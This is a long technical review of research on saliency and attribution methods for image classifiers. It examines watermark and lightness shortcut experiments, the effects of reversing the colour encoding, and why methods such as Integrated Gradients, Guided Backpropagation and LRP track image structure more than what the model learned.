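All five attribution methods gave the watermark more importance than the average pixel whenever it was visible, whichever training set the network had learned from. When the mark was absent, the same area received close to average importance. These are the values of the relative importance on the watermark (RIW) for the mark in its fixed position, averaged over cats and dogs:

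| Networks and test images | Deconvolution | Integrated Gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded, mark | 1.37 | 1.85 | 1.83 | 1.91 | 2.03 |
| Balanced, mark | 1.29 | 1.68 | 1.67 | 1.71 | 1.70 |
| Clean, mark | 1.77 | 2.38 | 2.32 | 2.25 | 3.03 |
| Confounded, no mark | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.16 | 1.01 |
| Balanced, no mark | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 0.98 |
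| Clean, no mark | 1.24 | 1.19 | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.14 |

Clark and colleagues describe the values for marked images as about 2, which is fair for most of the table but too high for Deconvolution. An RIW of 1.85 means that the mark, which covers 12.1% of the image, receives about 22% of the importance.

Every method gave the mark slightly more importance in the confounded networks than in the balanced ones, but the informativeness hypothesis predicts a much larger gap. By the rough estimate given earlier, the mark's fair share in the confounded networks corresponds to an RIW of about 3.5. Integrated Gradients gave it an RIW of 1.85 in those networks and 1.68 in the balanced ones, where the mark carried no information about the animal.

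The hypothesis also predicts a high RIW for confounded networks on unmarked images, but the highest value was 1.16. This result is weaker evidence against the hypothesis, since the methods may be unable to show that the watermark's absence mattered.

Integrated Gradients also ranks the networks in the wrong order, which is harder to excuse. Adding the watermark to a random half of the clean test photographs lowers AUROC by 7.3 points for the confounded networks, 2.7 for the clean ones and 0.7 for the balanced ones. With Integrated Gradients, adding the mark raises RIW by 0.74 for the confounded networks, 1.19 for the clean ones and 0.65 for the balanced ones. A developer who ranked the networks by the importance of the watermark would therefore suspect the clean ones first, although they were trained without watermarks and their AUROC fell much less than that of the confounded ones.

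The balanced networks show that exposure to the watermark during training lowers its importance, and that its association with the label then raises it a little. Comparing only the confounded and clean networks would also have been misleading, because it would suggest that learning the shortcut makes the watermark less important.

### How much the training set explains

To compare the two influences on RIW, Clark and colleagues used linear mixed models, a kind of regression for data in which the same items, here photographs, appear under several conditions. One model predicts RIW only from whether the watermark is present, and another only from the training set. The result of each is $R^2$, the share of the variation in RIW that disappears when one predicts every value by the average of its group. For two groups of equal size with averages $r_1$ and $r_2$,

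$$R^2 = \frac{(r_1 - r_2)^2/4}{\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{RIW})}$$

Take Integrated Gradients and the confounded and balanced networks. The published averages and standard errors imply a total variance of about 0.168. RIW averages 1.76 with the mark and 1.07 without it, so the presence of the mark explains $0.69^2/4/0.168$, or 71%. Over the same images, the confounded networks average 1.48 and the balanced ones 1.36, so the training set explains $0.12^2/4/0.168$, or 2%. The paper's own figures are 70% and 2%. For all methods, the percentages are:

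| Factor | Deconvolution | Integrated Gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark present or absent, all networks | 45 | 64 | 63 | 67 | 54 |
| Confounded or balanced training | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Confounded or clean training | 26 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Balanced or clean training | 33 | 13 | 13 | 10 | 17 |

Clark and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude from the second row that the methods have next to no ability to discriminate between informative and uninformative watermarks. The calculation pools marked and unmarked images, and the mark's presence causes so much variation that any other influence looks small beside it. A developer worried about a visible watermark is looking at marked images. For these images, the same averages and standard errors imply that whether training was confounded or balanced explains between 9% (Deconvolution) and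 19% (LRP-αβ) of the variation. If one picked a marked photograph at random for each kind of network, and if RIW is roughly normally distributed, the confounded networks would have the higher value in about 70% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference.

This effect is detectable, but a developer could not use it. They would need a balanced counterpart to notice that 1.85 is higher than it should be, and with one they could compare the accuracy of the two networks instead. A fixed threshold would not help either, because the clean networks have higher values than the confounded ones.

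The strength of the association also affects the percentages. The mark was either fully present or fully absent in the test images, while the training sets differed only in whether the split was 80/20 or even. A stronger shortcut might have produced a larger gap. The lightness experiment, described below, provides some evidence about this because its confounded networks relied much more heavily on their shortcut.

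All the differences were statistically significant ($p < 10^{-16}$), but the tests used photographs as the units of observation. The researchers averaged each photograph's RIW over five networks and used only one of the five divisions of the data. The tests therefore show that the gap between these particular groups of networks would persist with other photographs, but not how much it would vary between newly trained groups. The results from the five methods are also not independent evidence that confounding has a small effect, because all five methods explain the same networks.

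### Edge filters, raw images and a moving mark

If importance followed salience alone, maps made without a network should give similar results. The Laplace edge filter had an average RIW of 1.69 with the mark and 1.06 without it. Using the brightness of the image itself as the map gave 1.40 and 0.98. The Laplace average on marked images is close to those of the balanced networks, for which four of the five attribution methods gave values between 1.67 and 1.71. However, the maps themselves may still differ, because RIW only compares one area with the whole image, and two maps with the same ratio can distribute importance quite differently within each area. Clark and colleagues rely on visual comparison to judge how similar the maps are.

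They also looked for the main pattern of variation in each method's maps of the 1,440 marked test photographs. They subtracted the average map and used singular value decomposition to find the pixel pattern that accounts for the most remaining variation. The watermark was recognisable in this pattern for every method and every training set, and also for the edge filter and the raw images.

This analysis is weaker evidence than the RIW values, because the mark can be visible in the main pattern without being important. Even in the raw images, the mark is recognisable as an area of unusually low variation. It reduces the contrast of the photograph beneath it to between a fifth and two fifths of its original level, so pixels under it vary less from one photograph to the next.

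RIW had similar distributions whether the researchers placed the watermark at random positions or at a fixed one, so the main finding does not depend on one part of the image. The gap between marked and unmarked images was no smaller for the fixed position than for random ones, contrary to what informativeness predicts, but a method that cannot show absences would produce the same result.

### Reversing light and dark

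In the most revealing experiment, Clark and colleagues reversed the usual image encoding, in which black is 0 and white is 1. They repeated the fixed-position experiment with black as 1 and white as 0, training new networks on the same pictures. The mark raises pixel values under the usual encoding, but under the reversed one it multiplies them by a number between 0.2 and 0.4, which moves them towards zero. Reversing the encoding leaves edges just as sharp and does not change the absolute output of the Laplace filter.

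The new networks learned the task equally well, and the confounded ones relied on the watermark to the same extent, with an AUROC of 92.2 on confounded test images and 78.2 on balanced ones. The importance of the mark, however, depended on the encoding for three of the five methods:

| Map | Adding the mark, usual encoding | Adding the mark, reversed encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient SHAP, LRP-ε | RIW rises | RIW falls |
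| Integrated Gradients | RIW rises | RIW falls for confounded and balanced networks, no visible change for clean ones |
| Deconvolution | RIW rises | RIW rises |
| LRP-αβ | RIW rises | RIW rises, at least for confounded and clean networks |
| Raw image | RIW rises | RIW falls |
| Laplace filter | RIW rises | RIW rises |

The paper's results section reports the rise for LRP-αβ with all three training sets, but its discussion leaves out the balanced one. The paper shows the reversed-encoding results as histograms without averages, so it is hard to tell how large the reversal was.

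The earlier six conditions left open the possibility that a mixture of informativeness, suppression and novelty may have raised the mark's importance in all three kinds of network. This experiment largely rules that out for Gradient SHAP, LRP-ε and Integrated Gradients. None of the three factors depends on whether white is 1 or 0, so their effect should have persisted after the reversal. The reversal instead changed the size of the numbers under the mark, and these three methods multiply by the input value or by its distance from a reference input. The results for Deconvolution and LRP-αβ are compatible with a response to edges, but they don't rule out a mixture.

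With the reversed encoding, three common methods give the watermarked area less importance than they give the same area of an unmarked photograph, even though the confounded network depends on the watermark. A developer who trusted these maps could miss that dependence. With the original encoding, the developer would wrongly conclude that the balanced network depends on the watermark.

### Darkening and brightening whole images

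A second study replaced the watermark with a property of the entire image, its lightness. Clark and colleagues took 30,000 photographs, half with animals and half with vehicles, from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. They converted each photograph from red, green and blue to hue (the position on the colour wheel), lightness and saturation (how vivid the colour is), then adjusted the pixels' lightness values to follow one of three distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. The average lightness is ½ in the normal version, ⅓ in the darkened version and ⅔ in the brightened version.

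| Training set | Animals | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 50% darkened, 50% normal | 50% brightened, 50% normal |
| Balanced | 25% darkened, 25% brightened, 50% normal | 25% darkened, 25% brightened, 50% normal |
| Baseline | 100% normal | 100% normal |

In the confounded set, every darkened image shows an animal and every brightened one a vehicle, while normal lightness is no help. A classifier that used only this shortcut would have an AUROC of 87.5. The networks, which were again small and convolutional, achieved the following:

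| Networks trained on | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Baseline test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded set | 96.8 | 64.3 | 87.0 |
| Balanced set | 89.2 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| Baseline set | 87.5 | 87.7 | 89.8 |

The confounded networks lost more than 32 points when lightness stopped being informative, compared with 13 points in the watermark experiment. If attribution methods can reveal shortcuts at all, the lightness shortcut should have been easier to detect than the watermark.

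The measure was the relative importance on lightness (RIL), which divides the importance of the lightness channel by the average importance of the three channels:

$$\mathrm{RIL} = \frac{\sum_i |a_i^L|}{\tfrac13\sum_i \big(|a_i^H| + |a_i^L| + |a_i^S|\big)}$$

Here $a_i^H$, $a_i^L$ and $a_i^S$ are the scores of pixel $i$ for hue, lightness and saturation. The value is 1 if lightness gets a third of the importance and 3 if it gets all the importance.

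For four of the five methods, RIL was highest for brightened images and lowest for darkened ones, with all three training sets. The raw channel values necessarily follow the same order because brightening raises the lightness values without changing hue or saturation.

Comparing RIL between training sets is an imperfect test of informativeness. The lightness channel also shows the outlines of animals and vehicles, so it is useful to every network, and it is unclear how much more a confounded network should use it. Comparing images within the confounded networks is a better test. For these networks, a darkened image is as strong a sign of an animal as a brightened image is of a vehicle, and normal lightness is a sign of neither. A method that followed informativeness would therefore rank both darkened and brightened images above normal ones, but Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and both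 LRP variants ranked darkened images below normal ones.

Deconvolution was the exception. It gave lightness slightly more importance in both darkened and brightened images, but only for the confounded networks. With the other two training sets, it showed no noticeable difference between the three versions. A method for detecting shortcuts should behave this way, but the result is odd because Deconvolution's backward signal is not the gradient of anything the network computes. Deconvolution did not detect shortcuts reliably, however. In the watermark experiment, it too gave the mark the most importance in the clean networks, and whether training was confounded or balanced explained only 2% of the variation.

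The other methods also showed slight signs of what the networks had learned. The three versions of the images differed more in RIL for the confounded networks than for the others, especially with LRP-αβ. Clark and colleagues show the distributions but do not calculate $R^2$ for this study, so one cannot compare the size of this effect with that in the watermark experiment.

### Whether salience is the right explanation

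*Feature salience* attributes these results to low-level properties of the test images, largely independent of the model. Strong evidence supports a large influence of this kind. Adding the mark raised RIW in every case under the usual encoding, changing the encoding reversed the direction of that change for three methods, and brightness changed the importance of lightness for four. These effects could occur even if the network had learned nothing about watermarks or lighting.

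"Salience", though, can mean either conspicuousness to a viewer or large pixel values. A viewer sees the same conspicuous logo under either encoding. Methods that stop highlighting it when white becomes 0 are responding to large pixel values, which are only sometimes related to conspicuousness. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ kept highlighting the logo, so they come closer to measuring conspicuousness. Clark and colleagues infer from the reversal that raw intensity matters more than edges, which holds for three of their five methods. To tell which structures are likely to raise a false alarm, a developer needs to know which kind of method produced the map.

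The claim of independence from the model also goes too far. The mark is identical in all three cases, so salience cannot explain why clean networks give it more importance than balanced ones. Adding the mark raised RIW by 40% to 62% less in balanced networks than in clean ones, depending on the method, so training on uninformative watermarks removed about half of the effect. Part of this difference may correctly describe the networks, since the unfamiliar mark lowers the clean networks' accuracy. The paper states at one point that the results rule out informativeness, suppression and novelty, but later that informativeness and novelty cannot be dismissed completely. The later statement fits the data better. The slides Clark and colleagues presented in March 2026 have a similar inconsistency. One slide's title states without qualification that attribution is due to saliency, not informativeness,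 while the closing takeaways state that current methods "often" measure visual salience.

Suppression remains largely untested. The researchers treat the low values for balanced networks as evidence against it, but those networks may have learned to ignore the watermark, or novelty may have outweighed suppression.

A similar confusion between size and influence has appeared in language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* examined features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split a model's internal activity into simpler parts. SHAP at first seemed better than other methods at ranking these features by importance. This advantage turned out to reflect how active each feature was, and SHAP was no better at ranking their causal effects. The setting is too different for this to count as a replication, but the result suggests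 that the problem is not limited to watermarks.

If conspicuous features attract importance anyway, a method can succeed in a demonstration just because the informative feature was conspicuous. Clark and colleagues want researchers to re-examine earlier successes for this reason, such as maps of Atari games, where the ball stands out against a plain background, and of brain scans, where lesions stand out from the surrounding tissue. They extend the warning to benchmarks with artificial lesions, including one from their own group, and call for test images whose informative features blend in. The finding that the classifier used the horse watermark is more secure than most of these cases because it also rests on edited pictures. *Horses, airplanes, and the question of what explainable AI actually explains*, a retrospective from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute involved in the original work, describes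 this evidence. The new results instead cast doubt on the credit given to LRP.

### One small network and related methods

The experimenters controlled the watermark and the lightness but not the animals and vehicles, so they cannot rule out that the cat or dog in some photographs received at least as much importance as the watermark. At an RIW of 2, about three quarters of the importance is outside the watermark. Clark and colleagues argue that people inspecting the maps would still consider the watermark relevant. That seems likely from the example they print, but they did not ask anyone to read the maps.

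RIW also discards the sign of each score. In a confounded network, the mark is evidence for "dog", so its scores for that class should sum to a clearly positive total. In a balanced network, positive and negative scores on the mark could largely cancel. Maps from the two networks might therefore have the same RIW but very different totals. The researchers took absolute values on purpose, to measure importance regardless of class, and many published maps do the same. But signed totals might have separated the networks better, which would have been easy to check.

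All the results come from convolutional networks with three convolutional layers, trained from scratch. Clark and colleagues chose a common type of design that did well on the task. They argue that even if attribution methods worked better on some other architecture, this would help users little without a theory predicting where such improvements occur. That is a reasonable reply to the claim that attribution methods generally reveal what a model has learned, because one ordinary counterexample refutes it. But it does not show that salience dominates in large pretrained networks or in vision transformers. In the object and background tests in XAI-Units, for example, attributions changed substantially with the training data in both a convolutional network and a transformer.

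The researchers also kept each method's default settings. They argue that tuning the settings until the maps highlight the known watermark would be unrealistic, because a developer searching for an unknown confounder has nothing to tune against. The point is fair, but Gradient SHAP's default was to measure importance from an all-zero reference input, so reversing the encoding also changed the reference from a black image to a white one. A grey image or an average photograph might have given different results for both encodings, and a developer could choose either without knowing about the watermark.

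With that single reference, Gradient SHAP is effectively a noisy estimate of Integrated Gradients, and the two agree closely throughout the RIW table. LRP-ε is closely related to gradient times input in networks of this kind. The three methods whose results reversed with the encoding are therefore similar to one another, and the experiment tested about three separate approaches rather than five.

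The experiments omit several widely used methods, including the plain gradient, Grad-CAM, LIME and occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes. Grad-CAM is the most regrettable omission because it distinguished differently trained models better than any other pixel-based method in Yang and Kim's benchmark. LIME and occlusion derive their scores from changes in the output, so they might well have given the mark little importance in the balanced networks, whose accuracy barely depended on it. However, both methods can run into problems because a grey patch over a watermark can be just as unfamiliar to the network as a watermark.

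*Hide and Seek* (2026) provides some support for methods that hide parts of an image. It explains a model by hiding recognisable concepts instead of single pixels. In its shortcut experiment, a cue appeared in the training images at one of four rates, and the models depended on it more as the rate rose. A good method should then give the real concepts less importance as accuracy on images without the cue falls. The correlation between this accuracy and the importance of the real concepts was 0.85 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO with labelled backgrounds. This doesn't show that the method would have located the cue, because a less accurate model may react less to hiding anything at all, which would also produce a positive correlation.

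The paper was under review at *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026, according to the slides by Clark and colleagues. No independent replication or published reply seems to have appeared since. The code and both photo collections are public, so other researchers could easily retrain these small networks and add the missing methods.

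## Why visible structure can attract importance whatever the model learned

Several attribution formulas include the pixel values, so a map can reproduce an image's structure even if the model's weights contain none of that structure. This can happen even with a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$.

### Multiplying by the input

Gradient times input gives pixel $i$ the score $w_i x_i$. If two pixels have the same weight $w$, a bright one with value 0.9 scores $0.9w$ and a dark one with value 0.1 scores $0.1w$. If we reverse the encoding, so that each value becomes $\tilde{x}_i = 1 - x_i$, a model with weights $-w_i$ and an adjusted bias makes the same predictions, because $w_i x_i = w_i - w_i\tilde{x}_i$. The bright pixel now has the value 0.1 and scores $-0.1w$, which is a ninth of its earlier score in absolute value, although neither the picture nor the model's predictions have changed.

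This effect alone can produce results like those for the watermark. Suppose that all of a model's weights have the same absolute value, so it treats marked pixels like any others under either encoding. If a photograph is uniformly grey (0.5) and a watermark covering 12.1% of it brightens the pixels there to 0.85, the watermark's relative importance (RIW) is 1.57 under the usual encoding. Under the reversed encoding, the marked pixels have the value 0.15 and the RIW is 0.33.

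Integrated Gradients replaces the pixel value by its distance from the reference input, which gives $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ in a linear model. For the pixel of brightness 0.9, the score depends on the reference as follows:

| Reference input | Usual encoding | Reversed encoding |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | $0.9w$ | $-0.1w$ |
| Black image | $0.9w$ | $0.9w$ |
| White image | $-0.1w$ | $-0.1w$ |
| Mid-grey image | $0.4w$ | $0.4w$ |

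Only the first row depends on the encoding, because "all zeros" means black under one encoding and white under the other. In a linear model, reversing the encoding therefore has the same effect as keeping it and swapping a black reference for a white one. Clark and colleagues trained new networks after the reversal, and the new weights need not mirror the old ones. Even so, attributions from the three methods that multiply by the input or by its distance from a reference mostly changed direction, as the formula predicts.

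LRP-αβ also uses pixel values but did not change direction, possibly because its rule uses only each pixel's share of the contributions to a neuron. If all the pixels that feed a neuron become darker by the same factor, their shares stay the same.

Changing the reference only changes which pixels the problem affects, because a pixel that matches the reference scores zero whatever its weight. Sarpong and Commey list the average training image, a random training example and a blurred copy of the input among the common alternatives to zero. A blurred copy favours edges, where a picture differs most from its blurred version. The average image has the advantage that the map could also show an informative absence of a watermark in a fixed position. If half of the training images have the mark, the average brightness there is halfway between marked and unmarked (0.675 in the example), so a marked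 and an unmarked pixel both score $0.175|w|$.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, demonstrated the dependence on the reference without retraining the network. They added the same image $m$ to every input and corrected the biases in the first layer:

$$w^\top(x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b$$

The corrected network has the same weights, gradients and outputs as the original. For white handwritten digits on black, they used $m = -1$, which shifts pixel values from $[0,1]$ to $[-1,0]$. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks. Gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a zero reference gave different maps. These three methods have to give zero-valued pixels a score of zero, and those pixels are the black background in the original range but the white strokes in the shifted one. Apart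 from the sign, this shift is the colour reversal that Clark and colleagues tried nine years later, because $x - 1 = -(1 - x)$.

Integrated Gradients gave the same map for both networks when the reference was a black image, with every pixel set to the lowest value in the data. Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the inputs by a chequered pattern instead of a constant, and the pattern appeared in the maps with either reference. With another shift, they made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit. These shifts did not affect PatternAttribution because it uses covariances, which stay the same when every input is shifted in the same way.

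Integrated Gradients fails here because the input shifts by $m$ but the reference does not. If both shift by $m$, the difference $x - x'$ stays the same. Gradient times input and LRP-ε cannot be corrected this way because their reference is always zero. The ideal reference for a watermark would be the same photograph without it, but a developer searching for an unknown artifact cannot supply that.

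### Rules that partly reconstruct the image

Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation do not multiply by the input, yet their maps often look like drawings of it. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why with a network that has learned nothing. It has one layer of random filters $w_i$, followed by ReLU units and random output weights $V_i$, all drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. For a small patch $y$ of the image, the filters send back the following signals:

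| Method | Signal from filter $i$ | Average over many filters |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $V_i w_i$ if $w_i^\top y > 0$, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Deconvolution | $\max(0, V_i)\,w_i$ | 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | $\max(0, V_i)\,w_i$ if $w_i^\top y > 0$, otherwise 0 | $\dfrac{c^2}{2\pi}\,\dfrac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$ |

The condition $w_i^\top y > 0$ selects filters that resemble the patch, so their average points towards the patch. In the gradient, positive and negative output weights cancel this average. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative weights, so the selected filters add up and the patch reappears, whichever class the map is supposed to explain. Deconvolution does not select filters by their response, so its average is zero. Max-pooling restores the selection by passing on only the largest response in each neighbourhood, which makes Deconvolution behave much like Guided Backpropagation.

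The reconstruction works because convolutional filters are small. For filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colours, about a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1. In a random fully connected network, where every unit takes the whole image as input, 70,000 units gave a worse reconstruction than 64 filters in a convolutional network.

Trained networks reconstruct less, since their filters respond to some patches, especially those with edges, and ignore others. But this selection hardly depends on the class. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that a trained VGG16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, while the other two maps stayed almost the same. Randomizing the weights in the last, fully connected layers also barely changed the Guided Backpropagation map.

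The networks in the watermark study contain max-pooling, so the theory applies to their Deconvolution maps. After the colour reversal, Deconvolution gave the watermark more importance, while the raw image gave it less. This fits a partial reconstruction that favours edges better than a complete copy of the image. Partial reconstruction fits less well with the lightness study, where Deconvolution was the only method that responded to the association with the label.

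LRP-αβ can lose information about the class for a different reason. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, start with its simplest version, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, which passes relevance down through a matrix of non-negative shares at each layer. Suppose each layer has two neurons. The left one passes 70% of its relevance to the left neuron below and 30% to the right, while the right one passes 40% to the left and 60% to the right. If all the relevance starts on the left, it is split 57.2% to 42.8% between the left and right neurons five layers down. If it all starts on the right, the split is 57.0% to 43.0%, so the starting neuron has almost no effect on the result.

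Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one:

$$Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n \approx c\,\gamma^\top, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, v \approx c\,(\gamma^\top v)$$

The map is a multiple of the same pattern $c$, whatever relevance $v$ enters at the top. The last layers decide between the classes, but they can change only the map's strength or sign. In a VGG16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

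The proof does not cover $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the values used in the watermark study, because they produce negative entries. To test such cases, Sixt and colleagues fed pairs of random relevance vectors into the upper layers and measured how similar they became as they passed down through the network. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, their cosine similarity still reached at least 0.99 (1 means the same direction). The vectors did not converge under LRP-ε with $\epsilon = 0$ or DeepLIFT, but they did under PatternAttribution, even though that method handles suppressors well in linear data.

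Two networks may both detect a watermark in their early layers and differ only in how their last layers use it. A method whose attributions converge regardless of the last layers would then miss the difference between a confounded and a balanced network. But the convergence cannot have been complete in the watermark study, because LRP-αβ showed the widest gap between the two of any of the five methods. Training may have changed the early layers as well.

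*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) notes that products of non-negative matrices cannot explain Guided Backpropagation, because its rule does not have this form. It proposes a single explanation with milder assumptions, in which the signals sent backward align with the input from layer to layer. Under this explanation, changing the weights alters the map only if it destroys the alignment.

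### Feature leakage

The plain gradient avoids both problems, but it can highlight a place that is uninformative in one image because that place is informative in others. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, call this feature leakage. Each image in their BlockMNIST data has two blocks stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and the other contains the same square figure in every image. The networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the square changed almost none of their predictions, but their gradients highlighted both blocks.

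In a control experiment, the digit was always at the top, and the gradients highlighted only the digit. The square was just as visible as before, so its visibility cannot explain why it attracted importance in the first dataset. The difference was that no digit ever appeared where the square was. Leakage therefore reflects something the network has learned about the dataset, but it will still mislead a user who reads the map as an explanation of a single image.

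Shah and colleagues also study a simplified problem in which each image contains the signal in one block, chosen at random from the first half of its blocks. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, they prove that some classifier with the largest possible margin has a gradient that is equally large in all the blocks that could contain the signal and zero in the rest. In the smallest version, one of the first five inputs is $+1$ or $-1$, according to the label, and all other inputs are 0. The sum of the first five inputs is then a perfect classifier, and its gradient is 1 for each of those five inputs, whichever one contains the signal.

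Gradient times input would identify the right input here because the other four are zero. So multiplying by the input can also help, if zero means that nothing is there. In BlockMNIST, the lines of the square are not zero, so they could still attract importance.

Adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs with small changes chosen to mislead it, largely removed the leakage. It also improved gradient attributions on ordinary photographs. Shah and colleagues kept either the pixels with the largest gradients or those with the smallest, and retrained networks on what remained. With gradients from standard networks, the largest-gradient pixels gave less accurate predictions than the smallest-gradient pixels on two photograph collections when less than 40% of the pixels were kept. With gradients from adversarially trained networks, the largest-gradient pixels mostly gave more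 accurate predictions. Like other deletion tests, this one can favor attributions to suppressors, so the BlockMNIST results are stronger evidence.

### Randomising the weights

If a map depends on what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* turned this idea into a widely used test. The paper randomised the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps from the output layer down to the input, and compared the maps at each step with the originals. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, while the Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same throughout.

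Sixt and colleagues later found that a software error had kept the Guided Backpropagation maps constant when the early layers changed. Their own maps did change with those layers, but they confirmed that randomising the last layer had no effect. They also found that LRP-αβ and several related methods failed the test.

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. A bird remained recognisable in their maps after several steps of randomisation. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high if the researchers took absolute values, but when they kept the signs, it fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

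A second test is closer to the watermark experiment, because it changes the training data. The researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a 0, as if the network had learned what distinguishes that digit. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in sign, and the digit stayed visible. This test removes every association with the label, so it cannot show whether a method's output would reflect that one artifact had become uninformative.

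Part of the visible structure comes from convolution itself. Take a network that applies one random 3 × 3 filter everywhere, followed by ReLU units, and adds up the results. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k,l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. In a uniform area, the nine units around a pixel are either all active or all inactive, so neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. Near an edge some are active and some are not, and the gradient changes. Even an untrained filter can therefore produce a map of edges, although with many filters and random output weights these patterns largely cancel.

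### Objections to the randomisation tests

Failing a randomisation test does not prove that a method ignores the model. Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly in this test but clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in a deletion test that replaced patches of the image with blurred copies. They also showed that noisy maps have an advantage when similarity is measured with SSIM, and they argue that randomising from the top leaves much of the network unchanged.

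A network can be written as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ stands for the lower layers and $g$ for the upper ones. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, the output cannot depend on it, whatever $g$ does, so a faithful map must give this pixel a score of zero both before and after $g$ is randomised. When Binder and colleagues kept the first twelve layers of a VGG16 and randomised the rest, LRP continued to highlight the outline of a fish, a golf ball and a flagstick, and to ignore the surface of a lake. In a ResNet-34, whose connections can bypass layers, the scores of the 1,000 classes before and after randomising a single layer were still clearly correlated, so a faithful map should not change much either.

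The objection is sound for partial randomisation. It is weaker when randomising every layer leaves a map largely unchanged, or when the map is the same for two classes with very different scores. The deletion test is also questionable evidence, because such tests favour suppressors.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raises a different objection, that the choice of task can confound the result. Its test images each contained two objects, such as a digit and a geometric shape. One model learned to name the digit and another learned to name the shape. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object each model had learned to name, and the maps of an untrained model looked different. This is good evidence that Guided Backpropagation does not always ignore training. But a network that has to name digits may stop responding to shapes in its early layers, whereas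 a balanced network may still have to detect the watermark to discount it.

Hedström and colleagues proposed a modified test, which *REPEAT* (2024) describes as a cheaper alternative to the original. It randomises all the weights at once and compares how complex the maps are, instead of how similar. In the notation of *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which applies the test to satellite and aerial images, the result is

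$$\Psi = \frac{\xi(\text{map of the random model}) - \xi(\text{map of the trained model})}{\xi(\text{map of the trained model})}$$

where $\xi$ measures complexity. A high positive value is good, as it means that the map becomes more disordered when the model has learned nothing. A method that adds equal noise to both maps gains little, because the noise makes both of them complex. The test still compares a trained network with a random one, however, so a method could pass it and give an uninformative watermark as much importance as an informative one.

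The original test is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new type of image classifier and reports rank correlations of absolute values. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it as a measure of fidelity to the model and cites Binder and Hedström.

### What absolute values and averages hide

Taking absolute values can make the maps of unrelated models look alike. Suppose a fifth of an image's pixels are white (1) and the rest are black (0), and two linear models have independent, normally distributed random weights. Their gradient-times-input maps have an expected correlation of zero. Taking absolute values raises the correlation to 0.58, because both maps are then positive at the white pixels and zero at the black ones.

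Taking absolute values also weakens a consistent signal. Suppose each of the 1,983 pixels under the watermark has a score made up of random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and, in the confounded network only, a constant $0.5\sigma$ in favour of "dog". The average absolute score is $0.80\sigma$ without the constant and $0.90\sigma$ with it, an increase of 12%. The average signed score rises from about zero to $0.5\sigma$, which is 22 times its standard error if the noise is independent from pixel to pixel. The measured RIW for Integrated Gradients was 10% higher in confounded networks than in balanced ones. A gap of that size is compatible with a clearer difference in the signed scores, but doesn't prove there was one.

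The averaging in RIW can also hide differences. A pixel whose three colour channels have scores of 0.3, −0.3 and 0 counts as 0.2, although the scores sum to zero. A network that uses only the logo can have the same RIW as one that uses only the text.

In a linear model, signed totals would avoid the dependence on brightness if one compared the same photograph with and without the mark. Writing $W$ for the pixels under the mark and $x^{+}$ for the marked version, the change in their total score is

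$$\sum_{i \in W} w_i\,(x^{+}_i - x'_i) - \sum_{i \in W} w_i\,(x_i - x'_i) = \sum_{i \in W} w_i\,(x^{+}_i - x_i) = f(x^{+}) - f(x)$$

Neither the choice of reference input nor reversing the encoding affects the total, so it measures only how much the mark changes the model's output.

Deep networks satisfy this equation only in part. If the reference stays fixed, the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores over the whole image still changes by exactly $f(x^{+}) - f(x)$, but some of the change can fall on pixels outside the mark because the mark alters their gradients. A developer who has both versions of the photograph can obtain $f(x^{+}) - f(x)$ without any attribution method by running the model twice.

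## Natural confounders, and whether attributions help to remove them

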